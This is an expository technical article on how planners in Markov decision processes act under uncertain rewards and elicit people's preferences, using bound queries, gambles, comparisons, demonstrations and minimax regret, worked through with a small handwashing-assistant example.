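# Reward uncertainty and preference elicitation in sequential decision making: methods and test domains

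## Planning when the reward is not known

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they want well enough to make decisions for them. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it when a program must act over many steps and nobody can write down exactly what the program should aim for. Such a program needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each action it might take in each situation. Given this function and a model of how the world responds, the program can compute good behaviour, but the numbers are harder to obtain. Research on reward uncertainty asks how a planner can act well while it knows only part of the reward, and how it can learn the part that matters without tiring the person who has to answer.

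### The model

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Boger, Hoey and colleagues (2006), in *A Planning System Based on Markov Decision Processes to Guide People with Dementia*, built an MDP for a device that guides a person through handwashing. Its states record where the hands are, whether the water is running, which step the person last finished, and which prompts the device has given. Its actions are eighteen spoken prompts (six subtasks, each at three levels of detail), waiting, and calling a caregiver.

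Discounting shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by a factor of γ^t. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as about 6 today. Boger and colleagues give two reasons for it: the sum of rewards stays finite even though nobody can say in advance when the washing will end, and quicker completion scores higher. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted sum of rewards,

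V = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

Much of what follows rests on a rearrangement of that sum. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can count how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted:

f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the policy is in s and takes a at step t).

These counts are the policy's occupancy frequencies. The policy's value is the sum of each count times the matching reward: V = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a), or r·f for short.

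The counts depend on the policy and on the transition probabilities, and the reward plays no part in them. A planner can therefore compute f for a policy once and afterwards find that policy's value under any reward whatever with a multiplication and a sum. In mathematical terms, value is linear in r. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), use policies and occupancy frequencies interchangeably, because dividing f(s, a) by the total for state s gives back the probability with which the policy picks a there. A set of counts belongs to a real policy when it satisfies a bookkeeping condition for every state s′:

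Σₐ f(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ f(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

where β(s′) is the chance of starting in s′. Discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it.

Linearity also makes a person's answers easy to use. Policy f beats policy g when r·(f − g) is positive, so the answer "I prefer f" rules out every reward on one side of a flat boundary. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no comparison, so a planner may fix one of them as the unit.

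### Why people cannot simply write the reward down

A planner can estimate transition probabilities from data. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) point out that a planner generally cannot learn the reward this way unless the objective is a simple quantity that an instrument can measure. Otherwise, someone has to specify the reward, possibly again for each new user. Regan and Boutilier name three difficulties that this person faces.

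A reward function requires numerical values, which people may be unable to give even when they know what they prefer. A caregiver may be certain that clean hands matter more than sparing someone a reminder, yet have no idea whether they matter thirty times as much or a hundred. The handwashing planner still requires specific values, and its reward table assigns 300 to completion and −3 to the mildest prompt.

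The number of rewards to specify is also a problem. The handwashing model has 22,302,720 states and twenty actions, so there are about 446 million state-action pairs to assess. Boger and colleagues needed a table of only eight lines because they made the reward a sum of terms that each depend on one or two features, such as the type of prompt or the step just reached. This additive form saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that people's preferences have the same form. Under their table, a fourth reminder carries the same penalty as the first, though a tired and irritated person might not weigh them equally.

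The remaining difficulty is that people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A caregiver asked how good it is to prompt someone who is standing puzzled at the tap will probably say it is good, because it gets the washing going again. But that benefit comes later, and the planner already works it out from the transition probabilities. The reward for the prompt alone is a small negative number, which represents the nuisance of being told what to do. If the caregiver includes the later benefit in the reward, the planner counts it twice and the device will prompt too often.

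In practice, designers often guess a reward, look at the resulting behaviour and adjust. Boger and colleagues changed their reward table repeatedly until simulated trials looked right to them. They set the penalty for calling the caregiver at −1000 so that the planner would never call, because they were comparing it with a human caregiver who had no such action. The penalty was not an estimate of what a caregiver's time is worth, and they note that a deployed device would need a much smaller one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports correspondence with researchers about how they had chosen their rewards for self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight publications described the process, and in every case they had tuned a linear reward by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them.

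A planner needs precise rewards only where the precision separates policies that differ in value by a worthwhile amount. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes the best policy as extremely sensitive to the reward values, while Regan and Boutilier observe that a planner can often decide well without a complete reward function. These claims seem to conflict, but they are consistent because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Each policy that is ever optimal is optimal over a whole region of possible rewards. Changes within that region don't affect the choice of policy, but at its boundary a tiny change can make another policy optimal. The two policies have equal value at the boundary, so a planner that lands just on the wrong side picks the wrong policy but loses very little value. Many questions about the rewards are therefore unnecessary.

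### Asking and watching

A planner can learn about an unknown reward in two main ways. In elicitation, it chooses questions for a person to answer. In inference, known as inverse reinforcement learning, it observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Elicitation can target the exact number the planner lacks, but it takes the person's time and patience. With inference, the planner is limited to what the behaviour happens to reveal. It also has to map the person's movements onto its own states and actions, which *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes as a serious drawback of learning from demonstrations.

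The planner needs an assumption about how answers or actions, including mistaken ones, depend on the reward. The same method can then use both kinds of evidence. Regan and Boutilier treat an expert's initial bounds, answers to questions and observed policies all as linear constraints on one set of possible rewards.

Even a reward that a designer has written down can be treated as evidence about the true reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer who does not expect her robot to encounter lava and so leaves lava out of its reward. A robot that took this reward literally would treat lava as harmless. The paper's method instead assumes only that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind, and infers a probability distribution over what they truly wanted. If the training environment contained no lava, the written reward provides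 no information about it, so the robot has reason to be cautious. Often, part of the reward is known and part is not. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from a prior that fixes some reward weights and leaves others uncertain, then selects the most informative comparisons, which turn out to be those that concern the uncertain weights.

### The elicitation loop

Most elicitation methods repeat some version of a cycle in which they represent the uncertainty, choose a policy, choose a question, and update on the answer, until a stopping condition is met. Regan and Boutilier's 2011 version starts with a feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with what the planner knows so far. At first, the planner may know only rough upper and lower bounds on each reward. The planner then computes the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over this set, where regret is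 the value a policy loses relative to the best policy for a given reward function. It uses that policy to select a question for the user, then removes every reward function that contradicts the answer. It repeats these steps until the worst-case regret falls below a preset tolerance, then returns the policy.

Other methods keep the cycle but change its parts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the set with a probability distribution over the parameters of a reward model. Each round selects one comparison from a fixed pool, obtains the person's choice and updates the distribution, until the method reaches a limit on the number of questions. The loop does not involve a policy. The limit restricts how much the person has to answer but, unlike a regret tolerance, guarantees nothing about the resulting policy. Reaching a regret tolerance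 may take many questions.

The methods also differ in how closely they link planning and asking. In interactive value iteration, a planning algorithm runs as usual and stops to ask a question only when it cannot establish that one of two actions is better under every reward still possible. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* improves on this by delaying the questions. If the algorithm cannot rank two actions but then finds a third that beats both, it no longer needs to ask about the first two.

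In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) separate preference elicitation from planning. They first learn how much weight people give to six outcomes of a transplant system, including life years gained and survival on the waiting list, then pass the weights to an optimiser that searches for a good allocation policy. Their questions describe hypothetical outcomes that need not be achievable under any existing policy, so some answers may not help with the current decision. However, the weights remain usable when the supply of donor hearts or clinical practice changes, whereas a method that elicited only the preferences needed for one decision might require further questions.

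Choosing questions is also a sequential problem. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that a planner evaluating each question separately can undervalue one that is useful only with its follow-up.

### How researchers test a method

Researchers usually test these methods on a simulated respondent before they test them on people. They draw a true reward at random and hide it from the planner, and the respondent uses it to answer the planner's questions. They then count the questions and measure how much value the planner's policy loses. In their random test problems, Regan and Boutilier drew a true value for each reward, placed an interval of random width around it at a random position, and gave the planner only the intervals.

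Regan and Boutilier's 2009 experiments measure a policy's loss in two ways. Max regret is the most the policy could lose under any reward still in the feasible set, and a planner can compute it in real use as well as in experiments. True regret is what the policy actually loses under the hidden reward, so it can be measured only when someone knows that reward. Max regret is a guaranteed upper bound on true regret and is often much larger.

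Such tests are easy to repeat, so they are useful for comparing methods. On random MDPs with 300 states, five actions and ten reward levels, *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* reports about 120 questions for the original algorithm and about 40 for the best modified one. Adding reward levels increased the number of questions far more than adding states did. This is encouraging for large models like the handwashing planner, which has millions of states but only a handful of distinct rewards.

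The comparison between methods depends on how the simulated respondent behaves. Zilberstein and colleagues tested several algorithms on twenty random weight vectors, with a limit of 250 questions. Random questioning never reached the target precision. With exact answers, their own algorithm needed almost the same number of questions as a rival algorithm with near-optimal theoretical guarantees. When the simulated respondent made random errors, their algorithm ended with 30 per cent less error than the rival. A ranking of methods based on perfect answers may therefore be a poor guide to which one to use with people.

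Zilberstein and colleagues then put their questions to 26 people, who answered about 40 each on average, close to the simulated figure, though individuals ranged from 17 to 74. Because a person's true reward cannot be observed, the researchers could not compute true regret. Instead, they asked each participant ten more random questions and checked whether the learned weights predicted the answers. The weights did so 75.8 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent when "too close to call" answers were excluded. These figures leave out everyone who gave up partway, after about eight questions on average. Simulated respondents never give up, and because they look up r(s, a) in a table, they never confuse immediate reward with long-term value. The standard test therefore misses that confusion, which is one of the three difficulties that made elicitation necessary.

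Besides random MDPs, these experiments repeatedly use autonomic computing, in which computer systems manage their own resources, and assistive technology. Regan and Boutilier (2011) evaluated their methods on both in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*.

### A handwashing device in miniature

A much smaller version of the handwashing problem, with invented numbers, can be worked through by hand. The later system that Hoey, Poupart and colleagues describe in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* helps by giving verbal or visual prompts or by calling a human caregiver, and the small version keeps both kinds of help.

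Completing the task earns a reward of 10, which sets the scale for the other rewards. Each prompt subtracts p, and the caregiver setting up the device can say only that p is between 0 and 1.5. Each call to a caregiver subtracts c, which is between 3 and 9. Because the reward is additive, three numbers are enough to describe a policy: the probability that the person finishes, the expected number of prompts and the expected number of calls. These numbers make up f and already include any discounting. The value of a policy is 10 × completion − p × prompts − c × calls.

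The device has three policies to choose from. Policy A never prompts, policy B prompts twice on average, and policy C calls the caregiver.

| Policy | Chance of completion | Expected prompts | Expected calls | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 8 − 2p |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 − c |

The device already has the counts, which come from a model of how the person behaves at the sink. It has to get p and c from the caregiver.

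## What a person can be asked, and what an answer reveals

In the handwashing example, the caregiver's cost for a prompt, p, is between 0 and 1.5, and their cost for a call, c, is between 3 and 9. These ranges form a rectangle, and each point in it is a reward function the caregiver might have. To narrow down the possibilities, the device asks the caregiver to choose between things they can picture, then works out what the choice implies about p and c.

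Answers without errors all have the same mathematical form. Let x and y be the counts of rewarded events (completions, prompts and calls) in two options, so that the options are worth r·x and r·y. If the caregiver prefers x, then

r·(x − y) ≥ 0.

The boundary of this constraint is a straight line in the rectangle. Different forms of evidence present a person with different options, so the possible lines also differ.

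| Evidence | What the caregiver answers or does | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Bound query | Agrees that a prompt costs at most 1 | p ≤ 1 |
| Standard gamble | Prefers a wash finished with one prompt to a 90 per cent chance of one finished with none (and otherwise unfinished) | 10 − p ≥ 9, so p ≤ 1 |
| Comparison of event counts | Prefers six prompts to one call, with the wash finished either way | 10 − 6p ≥ 10 − c, so c ≥ 6p |
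| Comparison of policies | Prefers policy B to policy C | 8 − 2p ≥ 10 − c, so c ≥ 2 + 2p |
| Demonstration | Helps in person, and acts as policy B would | p ≤ 1.25 and c ≥ 2 + 2p |

### Bounds and gambles

In a bound query the planner asks "Is r(s, a) ≥ b?", where b lies between the current limits on that reward. A yes raises the lower limit to b, and a no lowers the upper limit to b. Regan and Boutilier start with this form in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* because the person only has to answer yes or no, not give the reward as a number. If the person answers "I'm not sure", the planner can confine the reward to a narrow band around b. The planner can also ask about any state and action, including situations that rarely arise at the sink, whereas a program that learns from rewards as it receives them finds out only about the situation it is in.

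A caregiver who doesn't know how large a penalty to assign to a prompt may not know whether it should be more than 1 either. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* criticises bound queries on this ground. Regan and Boutilier avoid the problem with the standard gamble, a device from decision analysis in which a person compares a certain outcome with a lottery between a better outcome and a worse one. If the better outcome has a utility of 1 and the worse one 0, a lottery with probability q of the better outcome has an expected utility of q, so anyone who prefers the certain outcome must value it at q or more. The probability serves as the measure, so the person doesn't have to think in units of reward. Wang and Boutilier used such gambles to build elicitation procedures for one-off decisions.

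In the table, the lottery has two outcomes: an unprompted wash that succeeds, worth 10, and an unprompted wash that fails, worth 0. A 90 per cent chance of success is therefore worth 9. If someone prefers a finished wash with one prompt to that lottery, the prompt lowers the value of the wash by at most 1 for them. To test whether a call lowers the value by at most 6, the device would ask the person to choose between a finished wash with one call and a 40 per cent chance of a finished wash without help.

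These gambles concern whole washes, so the benefit of getting the washing done is explicit. If a gamble concerned a single prompt, the caregiver could still count that benefit as part of the prompt's own reward. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their bound-query method does not resolve this confusion.

### Comparing trajectories, counts and policies

A trajectory is a record of the states and actions in one run, such as a video of one person washing their hands. The caregiver compares two trajectories and says which went better. If they answer without error, the discounted sum of rewards along the preferred trajectory is at least as large as the sum along the other. Each recording shows the consequences of the prompts, so the caregiver can judge the result as a whole and leave the planner to divide the credit among the steps.

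Recordings also contain many details that are not part of the reward. The caregiver may prefer one recording because the person in it looks more cheerful, and the planner will attribute the choice to prompts and calls. Some comparisons are also uninformative. Suppose one recording shows a finished wash after four prompts and the other shows an unfinished wash with none. Preferring the first implies 10 − 4p ≥ 0, or p ≤ 2.5, a bound the device already had.

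Regan and Boutilier suggest showing a summary of the rewarded events instead, such as six prompts versus one call. The summary is quick to read and leaves out the distractions, but it also leaves out anything the designer forgot to put in the reward, so the caregiver cannot object to it.

Asking someone to compare policies comes closest to the decision that the planner has to make. If the caregiver prefers B to C, the device discards only a ninth of the rectangle, but the answer settles which of the two policies to use. However, the person answering has to understand the policies first. Three numbers describe each policy in the small example, but a policy for the full handwashing model specifies an action for each of its millions of states. Regan and Boutilier consider direct comparison of policies cognitively demanding, and suggest that a summary could describe the events to expect under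 each policy.

Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, build comparisons of counts into the planning algorithm. They assume that the order of the rewards, r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ, is known but their sizes are not. Only relative sizes matter, so r₁ can be set to 0 and rₖ to 1. Ordinary value iteration computes a number for each state by repeatedly taking the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Interactive value iteration instead keeps a list of the expected number of times each reward occurs. Each list describes a bag of rewards, and the algorithm chooses between two actions by comparing their bags.

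The algorithm first tries to choose without help. Suppose there are three reward levels, r₁ < r₂ < r₃, and one bag holds r₁ and r₃ while the other holds r₂ twice. A bag is at least as good as another, whatever the numerical values, if it has at least as many rewards at or above every level. Here the first bag has more at the top level, but the second has more at or above the middle level, so the better bag depends on the values. For two bags with counts v and v′, the algorithm next solves a linear program to find the minimum of (v − v′)·r over all reward values still possible. If that minimum is zero or more, v is at least as good under all of them. The algorithm runs the same check with the bags swapped, and asks the person, whom Weng and Zanuttini call the tutor, only if both checks fail. If the tutor picks v, the algorithm adds the constraint (v − v′)·r ≥ 0. In the example, with r₁ = 0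 and r₃ = 1, a preference for the first bag gives 0 + 1 ≥ 2r₂, so one answer halves the range for r₂.

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes these comparisons as much less demanding than stating the rewards. This is plausible when comparing two whole rewards with two others, but the algorithm's counts are discounted expectations, and after a few rounds most of them are fractions. In the handwashing example, the tutor would have to weigh 0.8 completions and two prompts against one completion and one call. Multiplying everything by ten gives a more natural question: would you rather have ten washes, eight of them successful, with twenty prompts in all, or ten successful washes with ten calls? The two questions are equivalent under the model because value is linear in the counts.

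### Learning from what a person does

Suppose a person acts in the best way for their own reward, and their behaviour has occupancy frequencies f. Then

r·f ≥ r·g for every policy g.

One demonstration therefore yields a constraint for each policy that the person could have followed but did not. A caregiver who follows B is taken to have turned down both A and C, so the last row of the table has two inequalities. A reward of zero for everything also satisfies all these constraints, because it makes every policy equally good, but fixing the reward for completion at 10 rules it out.

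Learning from demonstrations requires a strong assumption, that the person considered the alternatives. A demonstrator may never have done so, whereas someone who answers a comparison has at least looked at both options. If a caregiver keeps prompting because they don't realise that a colleague is free to help, the planner will wrongly infer that the caregiver prefers to avoid calls.

Demonstrating can also be physically demanding. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares twelve people who answered questions about pairs of robot trajectories with twelve people from an earlier study who had guided a robot arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, the first group rated physical demand at 3.8 on average and the second at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for the first group and 24.2 for the second, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Without the physical item,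 the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Answering questions took less physical effort, but there is little sign that it took less thought.

### Questions about one feature at a time

Whole outcomes are tiring to compare when they have many features. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, cite earlier research according to which people can meaningfully compare outcomes with at most five or six. An additive utility makes smaller questions possible. It has the form

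u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each local value function vᵢ assigns the levels of one feature values from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and each scaling constant λᵢ is that feature's weight in the total. In an example from *CSC 2534 Lecture Slides* (Boutilier, 2014), the weights for a car are 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for doors and 0.5 for power. Red and two doors both have a local value of 1, and 280 horsepower has 0.7, so a red two-door car with that engine scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

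The local values come from gambles over a single feature. With everything else about the car unchanged, would you take four doors for certain, or a 70 per cent chance of the best body type and a 30 per cent chance of the worst? Someone who takes the four doors gives them a local value of at least 0.7. In terms of the feature's contribution uᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, the answer means

uᵢ(four doors) ≥ 0.7 uᵢ(best) + 0.3 uᵢ(worst),

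which is another linear constraint. A simpler local question just asks which of two levels the person prefers.

Local answers can't show how much doors matter compared with power. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains that this requires questions about full outcomes. To keep these questions few and simple, Braziunas and Boutilier start with a familiar reference outcome and set one feature to its best or worst level, leaving the rest unchanged. The feature's scaling constant is the difference in utility between the best and worst versions, so n features require at most 2n full outcomes. With ten features of four levels each, there are over a million possible outcomes, but only twenty intermediate local values and ten scaling constants to find. A question can use a gamble to bound one constant or ask for a comparison between two, and Braziunas and Boutilier expect people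 to find the comparisons much easier.

All this depends on the person's preferences being additive, which requires them to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same chances. For example, one coin toss might lead to either a finished wash with five prompts or an unfinished wash with none, and another to either a finished wash with none or an unfinished wash with five. Both offer an even chance of finishing and an even chance of five prompts, so they have the same expected value under an additive reward. But a caregiver who thinks it especially bad to pester someone and still fail will prefer the first toss. Asking the person which toss they prefer, if either, is a quick check on the assumption.

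Where the check fails, a term can cover several features together. Braziunas and Boutilier work with such generalised additive utilities, whose terms may share features. Part of the utility can then move from one term to another without changing the total, so a single term no longer represents what the person prefers. They remove this ambiguity by fixing reference levels for every feature that shares a term with those in the question. Local questions then keep their meaning, but they need a longer preamble.

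Regan and Boutilier carried additive elicitation over to sequential problems in their 2011 paper on additive rewards. They work with factored MDPs, in which each state is a combination of feature values, and assume that the reward has additive independence. A policy's value then splits up in the same way:

V = Σᵢ Σₖ uᵢ(k) fᵢ(k),

where fᵢ(k) is the expected discounted number of times that feature i is at level k. The planner needs one number per level of each feature, and it can weigh each number by how often a policy produces that level. Regan and Boutilier developed heuristics for eliciting these rewards, along with exact and approximate algorithms that find a robust policy while parts of the reward remain unknown.

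The phrase "everything else unchanged" does have to cover more in an MDP. In a choice between cars, it covers the car's other features, but in a question about one moment at the sink, it must also cover everything that happens afterwards. Otherwise the caregiver will once again rate a prompt by the progress it brings.

### Answers with random errors

A single slip can do lasting damage under error-free constraints, because the planner may discard the person's real reward and never consider it again. The usual remedy is a response model in which better options are more likely to be chosen, without being certain:

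P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(x) − R(y)))).

R(x) is the total reward of option x, and β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the answers approach the error-free case. For pairs of options this is the Bradley–Terry model. The corresponding assumption for demonstrations is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(βR) and so rises exponentially with reward when β > 0.

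Errors are most common when the options are close in value, so a mistaken choice tends to lose little. If a prompt lowers the reward by 0.5 and a call lowers it by 5, policy B is worth 7 and policy C is worth 5. A caregiver with β = 1 prefers B 88 per cent of the time. If a call lowers the reward by only 3.5, C is worth 6.5 and the same caregiver prefers B 62 per cent of the time, though a more careful caregiver with β = 3 would still choose B 82 per cent of the time.

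When answers can contain errors, the planner keeps all possible rewards and adjusts their probabilities after each answer. The log odds of preferring x to y are β r·(x − y), so rewards far on the wrong side of the straight line from the error-free case become very unlikely, while those near it become only slightly less likely. β is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions the same.

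Under this model, a person chooses the better option more than half the time for any β above zero. A planner could therefore ask the same question many times, take the majority answer and be right in the long run.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

There is good evidence that people sometimes consistently choose the option this model defines as wrong. Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, describe a well-known case. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but people also tend to prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). The second implies 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and dividing by 0.25 gives the opposite inequality. A planner that treated both answers as correct would rule out every utility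 function. Adjusting β would not help with someone who reliably makes both choices, because one of those choices must be for the option with the lower expected utility.

Kahneman and Tversky's cumulative prospect theory explains such choices by supposing that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If so, a standard gamble can measure utility inaccurately. When someone prefers the certain outcome, the planner records that its utility is at least q, but the choice shows only that it is at least w(q), where w is the person's weighting function.

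Suppose each prompt lowers the value of an outcome to the caregiver by 1.4, and they treat a 90 per cent chance as if it were 75 per cent. A finished wash with one prompt is worth 8.6 to them and the gamble from the table feels worth 7.5, so they choose the certain wash. The device infers that a prompt lowers the value by at most 1. B would then be worth at least 6, always more than A's 5.5. B is actually worth 5.2, so the device would keep prompting someone it should leave alone. Asking the question again would produce the same answer.

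The harm is real but often small, as it was when Hines and Larson used standard gambles to question simulated respondents who followed cumulative prospect theory. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, there was no error in 68.5 per cent of cases. The error was at most 0.1 in another 19 per cent, between 0.1 and 0.15 in 8.5 per cent, and larger in the remaining 4 per cent.

Their own method arranges the questions so that the weighting cancels out. It begins by searching for a probability p* at which w(p*) is half of w(1 − p*), which took ten rounds of narrowing down in their experiments. Next it takes two outcomes s and t whose utilities it knows, with t the better. The person has to name a third outcome v that makes two gambles equally attractive: a chance p* of t and otherwise s, or a chance 1 − p* of v and otherwise s. Setting the two values equal gives

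u(v) − u(s) = [w(p*) / w(1 − p*)] × (u(t) − u(s)) = ½(u(t) − u(s)),

so v lies exactly halfway between s and t in utility, whatever the shape of w. The person pays for this accuracy. Naming a point of indifference is harder than saying yes or no, and the early rounds of questions do nothing to reduce regret. The method also assumes outcomes that vary continuously, as money does. There may be no number of prompts that is exactly halfway.

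Prospect theory also treats gains and losses differently, so elicitation must determine another scale, that of gains relative to losses. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) points out that separately normalised functions for gains and losses do not determine the full value function. In the handwashing example, a caregiver might establish that a call is six times as bad as a prompt without establishing how either compares with a finished wash.

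Comparisons between guaranteed outcomes avoid the weighting problem because they involve no probabilities. The device could test whether a prompt lowers the reward by at most 1 by asking whether a wash finished after ten prompts is better than an unfinished wash with no prompts. But this inference relies more heavily on another doubtful assumption about people, that the tenth prompt lowers the reward by as much as the first.

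### Errors of attention

A person can also go wrong by overlooking part of what they are shown. The response model has one β for the whole question, so it cannot represent someone who judges calls carefully and hardly notices prompts. *Asking Smarter Questions* replaces it with a separate β for each feature in each question:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₗ βᵢₗ wₗ(φₗ(x) − φₗ(y)))).

Here φₗ(x) is the amount of feature l in trajectory x, wₗ is its reward weight, and βᵢₗ is the attention it gets in question i. If the caregiver chooses six prompts over one call but ignores the prompts, β for the prompts is zero and the prompts drop out of the sum. The answer is then evidence that calls are bad, but not that one call is worse than six prompts.

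The new model addresses a different problem from the one Hines and Larson identified. The questions in the robot experiments compare trajectories without lotteries, so probability weighting never arises. The model would not correct for it if it did.

The researchers also set the values of β by assumption. These values would be hard to estimate from answers alone, because βᵢₗ and wₗ appear only as a product, so ignoring a feature looks the same as not caring about it. The robot instead tries to control what people attend to. It identifies features that earlier demonstrations covered poorly, tells the person it is unsure about those features, and asks the person to concentrate on them. The model then gives the named features a common positive β and all others zero. Without an explanation from the robot, every feature gets the same β.

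In simulation, most of the benefit came from the robot's starting beliefs, which excluded misleading evidence about the poorly covered features. These beliefs improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with the standard method. The explanations were less dependable: when one feature was poorly covered, adding them helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined. The simulated respondents followed their instructions exactly, so their answers contained no information about how to balance the named feature against the rest.

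The explanations worked better with real people. Twelve participants each answered ten questions per task about a robot arm carrying coffee. The researchers could compare the learned reward with a known one because they had told participants what the robot should achieve. The improved starting beliefs and the explanations each raised the score after ten questions, and together they raised it more than their separate effects would suggest. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly covered features. A robot in use would have to work out that list itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

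Participants showed no clear overall preference for the explanations. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. If people keep balancing the features after the robot asks them to focus on one, the model's zeros for the other features are wrong, and its estimate for the named feature will partly reflect choices they made for other reasons.

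## Planning against a set of possible rewards

Questions usually leave more than one possible reward, and the device has to start helping people wash their hands before the right one is identified. Policy B is the best of the three for some values of p and c and the worst for others, so the device needs a rule for choosing a policy while those values are uncertain. The rules in this section mostly treat the constraints as error-free and use no probabilities over the feasible set.

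### Worst value and worst regret

Most work on MDPs with imprecise parameters uses maximin, which ranks each policy by the lowest value it could have:

maximin value = max over policies f of [ min over feasible rewards r of r·f ].

Policy A, which never prompts, is worth 5.5 whatever the caregiver's costs are. B could be worth as little as 5 and C as little as 1, so maximin picks A. When each cost has its own range, as here, every policy has its lowest value when both costs are highest. A maximin planner therefore solves an ordinary MDP with p = 1.5 and c = 9, and the rest of the rectangle does not affect its choice. It picks A even though B is better whenever p is below 1.25.

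Minimax regret instead ranks policies by their max regret, the worst-case loss used in the elicitation loop. In symbols:

regret(f, r) = max over policies g of (r·g − r·f)

max regret(f) = max over feasible rewards r of regret(f, r)

minimax regret = min over policies f of max regret(f).

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this rule without endorsing it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* applies it to MDPs with imprecise rewards and reports the following figures for the handwashing device.

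| Policy | Worst value | Max regret | Costs at which the max regret occurs | Best policy at those costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 2.5 | p = 0, c anywhere in its range | B |
| B | 5 | 2 | p = 1.5, c = 3 | C |
| C | 1 | 7 | p = 0, c = 9 | B |

Minimax regret picks B. Maximin rejects B because it is worth only 5 when both costs are at their highest. Minimax regret counts a low value against a policy only if another policy would do better at the same costs. The best policy at these costs is worth only 5.5, so choosing B loses just 0.5.

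B's true regret cannot exceed its max regret of 2, which is a fifth of the reward for a finished wash.

A planner can lower max regret by randomising. If the device chooses B with probability 7/9 and C with probability 2/9 before each wash, its max regret falls to 14/9 (about 1.56), because each policy does well under the costs that are bad for the other. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* that the policy that minimises max regret is in general randomised. They also give a separate method for settings that allow only unrandomised policies. A care home may well be such a setting, since staff could find it hard to trust a device that sometimes prompts and sometimes calls them for no visible reason.

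### How much the worst case should count

B's max regret occurs only for a caregiver who minds prompts as much as possible and calls as little as possible. B is the best policy over about three quarters of the rectangle, and its regret exceeds 1 in only one thirty-sixth. Minimax regret does not take these proportions into account, and its choice depends on the edges of the feasible set, which people may think about less carefully than the middle. If the caregiver had said "at most 2, to be safe" for the penalty for a prompt, B's max regret would have been 3, and the rule would have picked A, which never prompts.

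Under minimax regret, the choice between two policies can also depend on a third that the planner does not pick. Suppose a call might cost as little as 2, while p again lies between 0 and 1.5. B's max regret is then 3 and A's is still 2.5, so the rule picks A. If no caregiver is available, C is no longer an option, so B's max regret falls to 0.5 and the rule picks B. This can't happen under maximin, because a policy's worst value doesn't depend on the alternatives.

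One response is to ignore the least favourable rewards. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, propose a percentile criterion that requires a probability distribution over the uncertain parameters. For uncertain rewards, the planner chooses a small probability ε and looks for the policy with the highest value y that it can promise with confidence 1 − ε:

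maximise y subject to Pr(r·f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose all values of p and c within their ranges are equally likely. With 90 per cent confidence, the device can guarantee 5.5 under A, 5.3 under B and 1.6 under C, so it picks A. With 80 per cent confidence, it can guarantee 5.6 under B, so it picks B. Delage and Mannor describe the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views, which someone has to set by choosing ε. At ε = 0, the criterion is the same as maximin, provided the distribution covers the whole feasible set.

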